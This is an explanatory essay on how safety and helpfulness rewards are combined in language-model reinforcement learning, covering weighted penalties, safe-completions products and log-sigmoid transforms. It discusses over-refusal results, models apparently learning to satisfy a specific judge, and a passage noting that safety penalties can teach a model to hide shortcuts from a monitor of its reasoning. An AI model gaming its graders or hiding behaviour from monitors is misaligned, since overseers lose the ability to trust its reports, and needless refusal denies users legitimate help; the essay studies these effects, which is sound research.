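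Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 for each and a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no value can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 for each of those and 0 for the other two, a total of 14.1.

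A second theorem gives two conditions under which the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad. First, for any standard, every large enough change to the world must make it either impossible or worse than that standard. (Formally, the set of possible states that meet the standard is compact.) Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy this condition. Second, at least one attribute left out of the objective must be able to fall far enough.

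Both theorems concern attributes that the objective leaves out, so neither predicts that a safety score with a positive weight will fall to its minimum. In the square-root example, safety is 0 for every k when its weight is zero, as the first theorem requires, but 0.10 at k = 10 when the weights are equal. That score is low because the weight is badly chosen, and a better weight would fix it. However, a positive weight can still leave safety at zero, as happens in the equal-weight sum with proportional returns and k above 1.

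Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* also distinguishes an objective that omits a feature from one that includes every feature but weights them wrongly. Neth also criticises the second theorem. In one of his examples, happiness and beauty both have value, but the objective includes only happiness. Optimisation ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is a slight gain if both started at 2 (a total of 4) but a loss if both started at 3 (a total of 6). The harm therefore depends on where the world starts and how far the neglected feature can fall. Neth adds that the compactness condition excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, even though neglect can still do harm in those cases.

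That second criticism matters for training because most safety scores cannot go below zero. Neth replaces compactness with a simpler condition. It requires that some neglected feature is currently above its minimum, and that every achievable state where it reaches that minimum is worse than the current state. When this condition holds, optimising the incomplete objective eventually leaves things worse than they were. This can happen even when the reward gives safety a large weight, because the safety score is itself incomplete. For example, a score that checks for four kinds of violation gives no weight to a fifth.

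Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people should keep revising the objective as the robot changes the world. Neth replies that this requires measuring the features that were too hard to measure in the first place. This objection is weaker when the only problem is a bad weight, because the developer already has a safety score and can raise λ when the score falls. Safe RLHF automates this adjustment and compares it with fixed weights.

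### How large the penalty has to be

The effort-splitting example suggests that a small safety weight will do little when capability has a wide range. In at least one experiment, a very small weight did a great deal. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, used GRPO to train a chatbot with 4 billion parameters to practise cognitive behavioural therapy. It held ten-turn conversations with simulated patients, and another language model judged each conversation on nine therapeutic skills and four safety violations: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or a patient's difficulty in functioning. The reward was

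R = (sum of nine skill scores, each from 0 to 1) − λ · (number of violations)

The team tried λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0.

| Version | Average skill | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Trained with λ = 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

A penalty of 0.1 is tiny on this scale. The judge rated each of the nine skills from 0 to 6, and the team rescaled each rating to run from 0 to 1, so improving one skill by a single point added 0.17, more than the penalty for a violation. Only a penalty above 9, the full range of the skill total, would have ruled out every such trade. Yet the small penalty cut the violation rate by about two thirds relative to the untrained model.

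The most likely explanation is that the chatbot rarely had to choose between the two goals. Most of the improvement came from responding to crises and to difficulties in functioning, which a skilled therapist does anyway. The rate of failures to address a crisis fell from 0.6 to 0.1 with the penalty and was 0.7 without it. GRPO compared four conversations with the same patient at a time, and when two were equally skilled, a penalty of any size ranked the safer one higher. Average skill was no lower with the penalty than without it. The apparent gain from 0.53 to 0.59 may be chance, since the main evaluation used only 20 conversations per model. For the same reason, the rise from 0.38 to 0.43 without a penalty is weak evidence that training on skill alone made the chatbot less safe.

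Penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often made training unstable. Huang's team attributes this to rewards that became negative early on and limited exploration too much. Negative rewards can't be the whole cause, because GRPO subtracts the group's average from every reward. The relative size of the two terms may matter more. Before training, the model's conversations averaged about 1.4 points for skill, out of a possible 9, and about 1.5 violations. At λ = 1.0, the violations therefore subtracted about as much as the nine skills added. At λ = 0.2, they subtracted only about 0.3, so the instability there is harder to explain. Summed rewards have also collapsed in mathematics training, so penalties are not the only source of instability.

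By the end of training, the skill total had risen from 1.4 to about 5.3, while the penalty for each violation was still 0.1. This is a mild form of the effort-splitting problem. A developer who chooses λ by looking at the untrained model is basing it on scores that training will change.

#### A weight large enough to put safety first

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, went to the other extreme with SAFE-PRO, a method for models that read both images and text. It targets requests that are dangerous only in combination, such as a photograph of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner with the instruction to follow the labels. The model can answer, refuse or ask the user a clarifying question. Its reward is

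R = 1.0 · safety + 0.2 · helpfulness − 0.3 · over-refusal + 0.05 · efficiency

Safety is 1 if the final answer is safe and 0 if it isn't. Over-refusal is 1 if the model refuses a harmless request, and efficiency is higher when the model asks fewer questions. The three terms other than safety can together change the reward by less than 0.6, so the safety weight is large enough that no gain in those terms can make up for an answer that is certain to be unsafe.

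In early experiments, Cai's team gave safety and over-refusal roughly equal weights, and the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. They give no figures for this, but some algebra shows what the two weights control. Suppose the model can't tell whether a request is harmful and estimates the probability of harm at p. Leaving aside helpfulness and efficiency, complying costs w_s with probability p, and refusing costs w_o with probability 1 − p, where w_s and w_o are the two weights. Refusing is the better choice if

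p > w_o / (w_s + w_o)

With equal weights, the threshold is 0.5. With SAFE-PRO's final weights, it is about 0.23, so the model should refuse or ask at a much lower level of suspicion. The formula has one best response for almost every p, so it alone doesn't predict swings. They may come from noise in training. Near the threshold, the two responses earn almost the same reward, and a few misjudged samples can reverse which one the update favours. A threshold of 0.5 would be especially troublesome if many training requests had p close to 0.5.

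The two experiments give no general rule for the size of λ. A penalty equal to about 1% of the skill range was enough for the therapy chatbot, where good practice and safety mostly coincided. Cai's team needed safety to outweigh all the other terms combined, or at least to weigh much more than the over-refusal penalty, on requests they had designed to make helping conflict with safety.

### Whether training finds answers that do well on both

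SAFE-PRO's results also show that a sum can improve two apparently opposed measures at once. Cai and colleagues removed one reward term at a time. They measured unsafe outcomes in conversations where the simulated user had a dangerous intention, and refusals on a separate test of harmless requests.

| Reward | Unsafe outcomes (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 15.83 | 19.70 |
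| Without the over-refusal penalty | 17.95 | 33.50 |
| Without the helpfulness term | 16.20 | 21.18 |

Unsafe outcomes were slightly less common when refusals were penalised, even though the penalty might have been expected to make the model more willing to comply with dangerous requests. The clarifying question probably explains this. Asking whether the user means to mix the two cleaners is safe, and it lets the model help afterwards if the answer is no. Once a policy has learned to ask, a sum with any sensible weights will give asking a higher score than refusing or guessing. The trained model asked an average of 0.62 questions per conversation, so it wasn't asking every time.

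*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports a case where training didn't lead to such responses, although they were in the data. The study used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much. Other language models score each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

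Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. Some versions trained on safety, some on helpfulness, some on one and then the other, and some on the average of the two scores, which is an equal-weight sum. Across all versions, larger gains in safety went with larger losses in helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Training on the average gave a result on the same line.

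This looks like a frontier that no combination rule could escape, but the scores that ToolEmu typically gives to different kinds of behaviour suggest otherwise:

| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse outright | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Complete the task directly but unsafely | 0–1 | 3 | 1.5–2 |
| Point out what is missing and offer options | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Gather information, then act safely | 3 | 3 | 3 |

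The average ranks the best behaviour first, as would a product. In the training data as a whole, safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated (R² = 0.01). The models learned to trade one off against the other, although the formula gave them no incentive to do so.

The selection of training pairs may be part of the cause. Plaut kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2, to make the preference clear. When the score is an average between 0 and 3, the worse response in such a pair can score at most 1. A typical refusal averages 1.5 and a typical unsafe completion at least 1.5, so neither could be the rejected response. The models learned to prefer good behaviour to behaviour that was poor on both measures, but no training pair taught them to prefer it to a typical refusal or a typical successful but unsafe completion. The filter also left far fewer pairs than for safety or helpfulness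 alone, which Plaut names as a possible reason for the disappointing result.

The combination rule would have mattered indirectly here. If Plaut had used the geometric mean, √(safety × helpfulness), both refusals and completions with a safety score of 0 would have scored 0, so either could have served as the worse response in a pair. Nobody has run that experiment, and the study is also limited to one benchmark, one training algorithm and four fairly weak models.

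#### Training on one goal after the other

Plaut also tested whether safety survives when helpfulness training follows it. Each stage then uses a single score, so no formula sets an exchange rate between them. The measure was

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

A value of 1 means that the helpfulness stage removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means that it removed all of it. The average was 0.84, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When the order was reversed, almost none of the helpfulness gain remained, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04 at the two training strengths.

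Plaut had expected helpfulness training to erode safety badly, as earlier work on chat models had found. The result is encouraging for developers who train in stages, but Plaut couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was simply weak. The starting scores make this plausible. According to one of the two judges, the four models began at 2.2 to 2.7 out of 3 for helpfulness and only 1.4 to 1.7 for safety, so safety had much more room to improve. The versions trained in stages also still lay on the same line, so most of the safety they kept came with less helpfulness.

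### A weight acts on the score

Raising λ increases the pressure on the policy to get a better safety score, whether by becoming safer or by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. Two clinicians rated the same therapy conversations as the TherapyGym judge. Before training, the clinicians and the judge both found an average violation rate of 0.38. After training, the rate fell to 0.13 in the judge's ratings and 0.20 in the clinicians'. With 20 conversations and four possible violations in each, the gap is only about six violations, so it may be due to chance. The chatbot may also have partly learned to satisfy this particular judge, which would produce the same kind of gap.

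Before training, the judge mostly erred the other way, by raising false alarms. On a set of conversations labelled by experts, it caught 61 of 71 violations and raised 68 false alarms. With so many false alarms, a larger penalty also punishes a lot of acceptable therapy, which is another reason the team's higher values of λ might have caused trouble. Huang and colleagues tested the trained chatbot with two simulated patients not used in training. Violations fell from 0.16 to 0.04 with one and from 0.09 to zero with the other, so the improvement wasn't limited to the original simulator, although the same judge did the scoring.

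A penalty can also teach a model to hide the behaviour being penalised. If a scorer looks for shortcuts in the model's written reasoning, the model can raise its safety score by taking the same shortcuts without mentioning them. A higher weight on safety would then improve the score while making the shortcuts harder to detect.

Plaut used two judges to guard against models learning one judge's habits. Models trained on one judge's preferences were evaluated only by the other. This takes little extra work and would catch errors peculiar to one judge, but not errors that both share.

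### Giving each prompt only one score

A developer can avoid adding capability and safety scores together by deciding in advance which one to use for each prompt. DeepSeek did this with R1's general prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes a similar design, in which answers to harmful prompts can earn a safety reward and answers to harmless or ambiguous prompts can earn a reward for completing the task. An answer must have the right format to earn either reward. This split gave a better balance between safety and refusals than scoring every prompt with one general preference model.

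Averaged over all prompts, the objective is still a weighted sum. If a share q of the prompts is harmful, it is

q · (average safety on harmful prompts) + (1 − q) · (average capability on the rest)

GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so an answer's capability is never weighed against its safety. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes the effect of the scaling factor k. The balance between capability and safety then depends mainly on the mix of prompts, which is easier to keep fixed than the scale of a score.

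*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) shows that a model can lose helpfulness when the capability term is left out of the sum. The study trained two models, one of them Llama, with GRPO, using a language model's estimate of the probability that an answer was safe as the reward. When safety was the only goal, the success rate of attacks on Llama fell to 4.0% in one run and 15.3% in another, but all 15 saved versions of the trained Llama lost to the original in a comparison of general answers.

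Adding a second term, a helpfulness reward on harmless and general prompts, restored most of the lost helpfulness. Llama beat its original version in 59.4% and 53.2% of comparisons, and its answers were shorter, so the judge wasn't just rewarding length. The other model, Qwen, partly recovered but remained less helpful than its original version. In three of the four runs, attacks succeeded no more often than they had under the safety reward alone. Most of the helpfulness lost in the safety-only runs had therefore not made the models safer.

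The design depends on classifying prompts correctly. An answer to a prompt classified as harmless gets no reward for being safe, so the policy can give up any amount of safety there for a small gain in capability. A simple classifier would get examples like SAFE-PRO's wrong, because neither the photograph of two cleaning products nor the request to follow their labels looks harmful by itself.

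## Multiplying helpfulness by safety in language-model training

Sorting prompts into harmful and harmless fails when well-meaning and malicious users could ask the same question. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking what wiring and battery would ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious. OpenAI had trained o3 to either comply or refuse, and its choice depended heavily on the intent the wording suggested.

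In August 2025, OpenAI published a replacement called safe-completions, which scores the answer instead of classifying the prompt. During reinforcement learning, the reward is the answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety. OpenAI used the method for both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5, according to its paper *From hard refusals to safe-completions*. When GPT-5 got the pyrotechnics question, it withheld the numbers, pointed to fireworks standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

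### Three kinds of answer

Training starts with a supervised stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI produces these examples by giving a reasoning model a prompt and the relevant safety policy, and telling it to consult the policy. A second model removes examples with unsafe answers. The model in training then sees the prompt without the policy, so it has to learn to recall the rules. OpenAI had already used this procedure, called deliberative alignment, for o1 and o3, but the examples for those models taught them to either comply or refuse.

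The new examples teach three kinds of response. The model answers harmless questions directly. If the topic is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without operational detail. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA adopted similar categories for its model, which are offering support resources such as helplines, refusing with an explanation, and answering only the harmless part of a request.

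OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy required a refusal whenever a user asked for something close to advice on wrongdoing. The new policy treats an answer as unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harm, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate. Intent still matters in one case. The model should refuse a user who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

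### What the product rewards

The reward for an answer is

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer that fully complies with the policy gets s = 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and borderline violations fall in between. Separate reward models produce the two scores from the prompt and the final answer, without looking at the model's reasoning.

An answer is directly helpful if it does what the user asked, and indirectly helpful if it supports the user's wider goals and well-being, for example by explaining a refusal clearly or suggesting a safe alternative. The reward model gives a single helpfulness score covering both kinds, and an answer that does very well on either gets a high score.

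These invented scores for a partly dangerous question show how the reward works:

| Answer | h | s | h · s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Instructions with some details removed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Flat refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

Because the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, the gain from extra helpfulness is proportional to safety, and the gain from extra safety is proportional to helpfulness. Making the general guidance more helpful by 0.1 adds 0.10 to its reward, but the same improvement adds only 0.05 to the reward for the instructions with some details removed. Full instructions gain nothing from being more helpful and a lot from being safer, while the reverse is true of a flat refusal.

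Without indirect helpfulness, the refusal with alternatives would also have h near zero and earn almost no reward. If the model then couldn't find any safe general guidance, the partly unsafe instructions would earn the most.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues wanted this kind of refusal from a "hostage negotiator" model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. But their crowdworkers kept choosing the more harmful response in conversations with harmful requests, and the models never learned what a sophisticated reply looked like after the first turn.

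Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for safe output and 0 otherwise, so a flat refusal earned full reward. In the mode without step-by-step reasoning, the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. With a second reward, which included a helpfulness score and capped what refusals and unsafe answers could earn, the refusal rate was 5.3%. Safety was also lower than under the safety-only reward, at 86.5% compared with 99.7% according to one judge and 98.1% compared with 100% according to another. Multiplying helpfulness by safety also removes the incentive for flat refusals, but the experiment shows only that the reward has to include helpfulness in some form.

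#### How much risk is worth taking

The value of a good refusal also determines how much risk the product accepts. Suppose a full answer has helpfulness h_F and a probability p that the safety model will give it zero, and otherwise it gets a safety score of 1. A refusal with alternatives is certainly safe and has helpfulness h_R. The full answer's expected reward is (1 − p) · h_F, so refusing is the better choice if

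p > 1 − h_R / h_F

With h_F = 1 and h_R = 0.5, the model should refuse only if the probability that the answer is unsafe exceeds 50%. Raising h_R to 0.8 lowers this threshold to 20%, and a threshold of 5% requires h_R = 0.95. If refusals earned no reward, the model should answer unless the answer was certain to be unsafe.

A 20% threshold might be acceptable for mildly inappropriate content but not for help with a biological weapon. Under the formula, both earn the same reward once their safety scores are zero, because no answer can earn less than zero. A developer could add a separate rule for the worst cases or give refusals more credit in the most dangerous categories.

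### Averages that hide unsafe answers

If the safety score is always 0 or 1, unsafe answers contribute nothing to the average reward:

E[h · s] = P(safe) · E[h | safe]

The expected reward is the chance that an answer is safe times the average helpfulness of the safe answers. A policy that is safe 99% of the time, with an average helpfulness of 0.60 when safe, has an expected reward of 0.594. One that is safe 90% of the time, with an average helpfulness of 0.70 when safe, has an expected reward of 0.63. Unsafe answers earn nothing, but a policy that gives more of them can still have a higher expected reward if its safe answers are helpful enough.

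OpenAI's evaluation measures these two factors separately, as the share of answers that are safe and the average helpfulness of the safe answers. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a model that answers easy questions well and the rest dangerously could still have a high average helpfulness, because the average excludes unsafe answers.

Averaging the products and multiplying the averages differ most when half of a policy's answers are helpful but unsafe (h = 1, s = 0) and the other half are refusals (h = 0, s = 1). The product is zero for every answer, so the average product is also zero. But average helpfulness and average safety are both 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. If every answer scores 0.5 on both measures, both methods give 0.25.

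The difference is the covariance, which measures whether the two scores tend to be high in the same answers:

E[h · s] = E[h] · E[s] + Cov(h, s)

In the example, the covariance is −0.25, the lowest possible value for two scores between 0 and 1. Among policies with the same average helpfulness and safety, training on the product of each answer's scores favours those that are helpful and safe in the same answers. Some evaluations also combine the two scores answer by answer. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the CoSA score, a dot product of the safety and helpfulness rewards, which multiplies the two for each answer and then combines the results. The paper also reports the two components, which show whether a higher score came from more safety or more help.

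### When every answer scores zero

When the reward is the product of helpfulness and safety, GRPO can learn nothing from a group of answers that all score zero. This happens if all the answers are useless, if all are completely unsafe, or if the group mixes unsafe answers with flat refusals. The last case is the most surprising, because the answers differ as much as possible on both measures.

The problem is common on prompts where the model rarely gives a safe answer. If the safety score is either 0 or 1 and each answer has an independent 5% chance of being safe, the chance that a group of eight contains no safe answer is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If each answer has a 30% chance of being safe, the chance of a group with no safe answer falls to about 6%.

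Alibaba avoided wasted groups in its own training by discarding every prompt whose eight sampled answers were all safe or all unsafe. That left 13,700 examples for the reasoning mode and 6,700 for the non-reasoning mode. The filter suits a reward based on safety alone. If the reward multiplied helpfulness by safety, the all-safe groups would still be useful because their answers can differ in helpfulness. Removing the all-unsafe groups saves computation, but it also means the model is no longer trained on the prompts it handles worst.

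OpenAI's design makes groups in which every reward is zero less likely. The supervised stage teaches the model to produce guidance and informative refusals before reinforcement learning begins, so each group is more likely to contain an answer with a positive reward. Indirect helpfulness keeps the reward for those refusals above zero. With intermediate safety scores, a mild violation can earn a higher reward than a severe one even when no answer in the group is fully safe.

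An answer that scores zero on both helpfulness and safety is the hardest to improve step by step, because the reward doesn't change until the policy samples an answer that scores higher on both.

### Tests against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The matched pair had the same architecture, pretraining data and training apart from safety training, in a setup like that of OpenAI's o4-mini. One model received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. People use both of these models, but GPT-5 was newer and more capable, so safety training can't account for all of its advantage.

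The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model labelled the answers safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also classified the prompts as benign, malicious or dual-use (where the user's intent was unclear).

In the matched pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the others. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a full point on malicious ones. Some of the gain on malicious prompts follows from the helpfulness scale, on which a flat refusal, the response the refusal-trained model had learned to give, scored the minimum of 1, safety education scored 2 and concrete alternatives scored 3. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on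 dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and was also more helpful.

Safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the matched models were about equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Among the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the relative drop in its overall rate of seriously harmful answers was even larger.

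The intermediate safety scores may explain the milder failures. Under the product, removing the most dangerous details from an unsafe answer can raise its reward, even if the answer still breaks the policy. A mild violation with h = 1 and s = 0.6 would also get a higher reward than a safe refusal with h = 0.5. This would fit one exception in the results. In the matched pair, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, and Yuan and colleagues thought the additional failures were probably low in severity.

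#### Human ratings

Because a model had done all this grading, OpenAI also recruited human reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five people reviewed each comparison, without knowing which model had written which answer. They used their own judgement of safety, not OpenAI's policy.

| Measure | Refusal training (matched pair) | Safe-completions (matched pair) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
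|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked which answer better balanced help against the risk of harm. In the matched pair, the safe-completion model's share of answers with the lowest safety rating was a third lower than the other model's, and GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's. These results make it unlikely that the gains came only from satisfying OpenAI's automatic graders.

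#### A missing comparison

The experiments show that safe-completion training did better than refusal training, but they don't show that multiplication was the reason. The safe-completion model also learned from different supervised examples, and its reward gave credit for indirect helpfulness. Either change could have made its refusals more useful even if the reward had combined helpfulness and safety in another way.

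An equal-weight sum would rank the five invented answers above in the same order as the product does. It would give general guidance 1.6, the refusal with alternatives 1.5, the partly edited instructions 1.3, and both extremes 1.0. The formulas can disagree, as they did about the full and partial answers in the earlier three-answer example, but the experiments don't show how often such cases came up in training.

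Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completions only with refusal training, which doesn't isolate the effect of multiplication. To isolate it, OpenAI would have needed to train other versions on h + λs, with several values of λ, while keeping the supervised stage and both reward models the same.

### GPT-5 and later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) credits safe-completions with significant improvements in the chat version of GPT-5 over GPT-4o on violent and non-violent illicit requests. But the chat version did significantly worse on threatening hate and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers checked the sexual content by hand and found that it broke the policy but was low in severity. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so these changes don't reveal much about the reward formula.

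OpenAI still uses the name "safe completion" for GPT-6 Astra, but the main measure in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the "safe completion rate", covers only safety, not helpfulness. It is the share of cases in which the safety policy does not disallow the model's response or actions, so a flat refusal counts as a safe completion. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI had called a similar measure "not_unsafe", which is a clearer description.

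OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals separately, and reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both in handling harmful requests safely and in helping with legitimate ones. The two results come from different kinds of prompt, so they don't measure how often a single answer was both safe and helpful. The comparison also somewhat favors Astra, because OpenAI built the benchmark from cases that existing models handled poorly. A new model is likely to score better on these even if it only makes different mistakes.

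Refusals remain an important part of OpenAI's approach. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For these users and topics, the company evidently wants a firm refusal, even if a more detailed answer might be helpful.

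### Products in other training methods

Researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University used a reward that looks like a product but is equivalent to a sum. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, gave an answer 1 if it was neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. With u = 1 for an unsafe answer and o = 1 for an over-refusal, the reward is

(1 − u)(1 − o) = 1 − u − o + u · o

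The last term is always zero because refusing a harmless request isn't unsafe. The reward is therefore 1 minus a penalty for each kind of mistake. Refusing a harmful request earns the full 1, so the method needs no separate credit for indirect helpfulness, but it doesn't reward the model for making that refusal informative.

Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with this reward cut the average success rate of attacks from 26.5% to 12.2% and over-refusal from 25.7% to 8.6%. Zhang and colleagues then trained a second model to criticise the first one's answers, which lowered the rates to 3.7% and 7.6%. These results are useful for training against both mistakes at once, but they are not evidence that multiplying works better than adding.

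The second model's reward included a product, which multiplied the improvement that the criticism caused (−1, 0 or 1) by 1 if the critic had labelled the original answer correctly and by 0 if it hadn't. Removing this label score made the critic's labels less accurate. Adding a separate reward for correct labels to the product made them more accurate than the product alone did, but made the criticism slightly less useful. One possible reason for the gain in accuracy is that, in the product, multiplying by zero also cancels penalties. If the critic wrongly calls a good answer unsafe and the revision makes it worse, the improvement is −1 but the product is 0.

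*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* also multiplies safety by helpfulness, but trains the policy on fixed pairs of answers. The policy learns to reproduce the difference between the two answers' rewards. When one answer is completely unsafe and the other is completely unhelpful, both products are zero, so training teaches no preference between them. The improvements the paper reports often came from greater helpfulness, with safety unchanged or slightly lower, so multiplying the scores evidently didn't prevent small losses.

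Orme, Yu and Tan (2026), in *SafeCtrl-RL*, used exponents to control the balance. They left the language model unchanged and trained a separate agent to choose among 11 ways of rewriting its instructions after an unsatisfactory answer. With q for the quality of the conversation, the reward was

r = q⁶ · s⁴

They also set the reward to zero if any critical safety measure fell below a threshold, such as 0.8. Above the threshold, gains in one score can still make up for losses in the other, although Orme and colleagues argue that the product prevents this. If both scores start at 0.90 and safety falls to 0.85, raising quality to about 0.935 restores the reward. Because quality has the larger exponent, this takes a smaller gain in quality than a plain product would require.

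The high exponents also make most rewards very small. An answer that scores 0.9 on both measures gets a reward of 0.35, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.001, so the agent gets little information about how to improve a poor answer. Across four language models, the average reward rose from 0.305 without the agent to 0.818 with it. Using the single best method of rewriting the instructions every time gave 0.807, so most of the improvement came from rewriting and trying again rather than from learning which method to choose.

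Developers can also multiply by safety while adding the other scores. *MOCC-R1* (2026) trains a model to respond as a counsellor, using a weighted sum of four quality scores multiplied by a safety score of 0 or 1. Scoring systems for simulated driving have a similar structure. *MOCC-R1* also reduces the reward when the model's response is inconsistent with its reasoning, rather than adding a bonus for consistency, which could give too much credit to a coherent but poor response. An inconsistent response still keeps at least a fixed share of its reward, while an unsafe one gets none.

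## Transforming the scores before adding them

The raw scores of a preference-trained reward model have no meaningful zero, so a developer can't simply multiply them. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) use a log-sigmoid method that turns each raw score into the probability that the answer is good enough and adds the logarithms, which ranks answers by the product of the probabilities. They derived this method from the KL penalty's effect on the starting model.

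### From the KL penalty to a logarithm

For a single prompt, let u(y) be the reward for answer y. Training with a KL penalty of strength β maximises

Σ π(y) · [u(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model and the sum runs over all possible answers. Moving u(y) inside the logarithm gives

−β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π₀(y) · exp(u(y)/β)] )

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between π and a policy proportional to the expression in square brackets. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is

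π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(u(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore keeps the starting model's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If one answer earns a point more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses the same formula to show that a policy trained on one set of weights concentrates on answers that suit those weights, which is a drawback if the developer later wants a different balance.

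Wang and colleagues started from the policy they wanted and looked for the reward that would produce it. They wanted the model to answer as the starting model would if someone kept only its good answers. By Bayes' rule, that policy is proportional to π₀(y) · P(good | y). To let the developer adjust the strength of training, they raised the second factor to the power 1/β. Matching this to the formula for π* requires exp(u/β) = P(good | y)^(1/β), so

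u(y) = log P(good | y)

If a good answer has to be both helpful and harmless, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that it is both. Separate reward models can't supply that probability, because they don't show how often the two judgements coincide. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the judgements are independent once the prompt and the answer are fixed. The probability of both is then the product of the two, and the reward is

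u(y) = log P(helpful | y) + log P(harmless | y)

Helpfulness and harmlessness may still conflict across answers under this assumption. It only requires that knowing whether a person finds a given answer helpful doesn't help predict whether they find it harmless. That could fail when both judgments depend on how people read the request. Suppose half of raters think a question about picking locks comes from a locksmith and judge a detailed answer both helpful and harmless, while the other half suspect a burglar and judge it neither. The probability that a rater finds the answer helpful is 0.5, as is the probability that they find it harmless. The probability that they find it both is also 0.5, but the formula gives 0.25.

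### What counts as good

A reward model trained on comparisons gives probabilities only for pairs of answers. Wang and colleagues therefore call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), known as the sigmoid function, the complete reward is

u(y) = log σ(r_C(y) − r_C(ref)) + log σ(r_S(y) − r_S(ref))

where r_C and r_S are the raw helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Subtracting the reference score removes the problem of the arbitrary zero, because moving the zero changes both scores equally.

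The reference sets the bar for each property. When training for harmlessness alone, the team used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. A canned refusal would set too low a bar for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores. Lowering the reference for one property makes its term level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other. The choice of reference therefore has much the same effect as a weight in a weighted sum.

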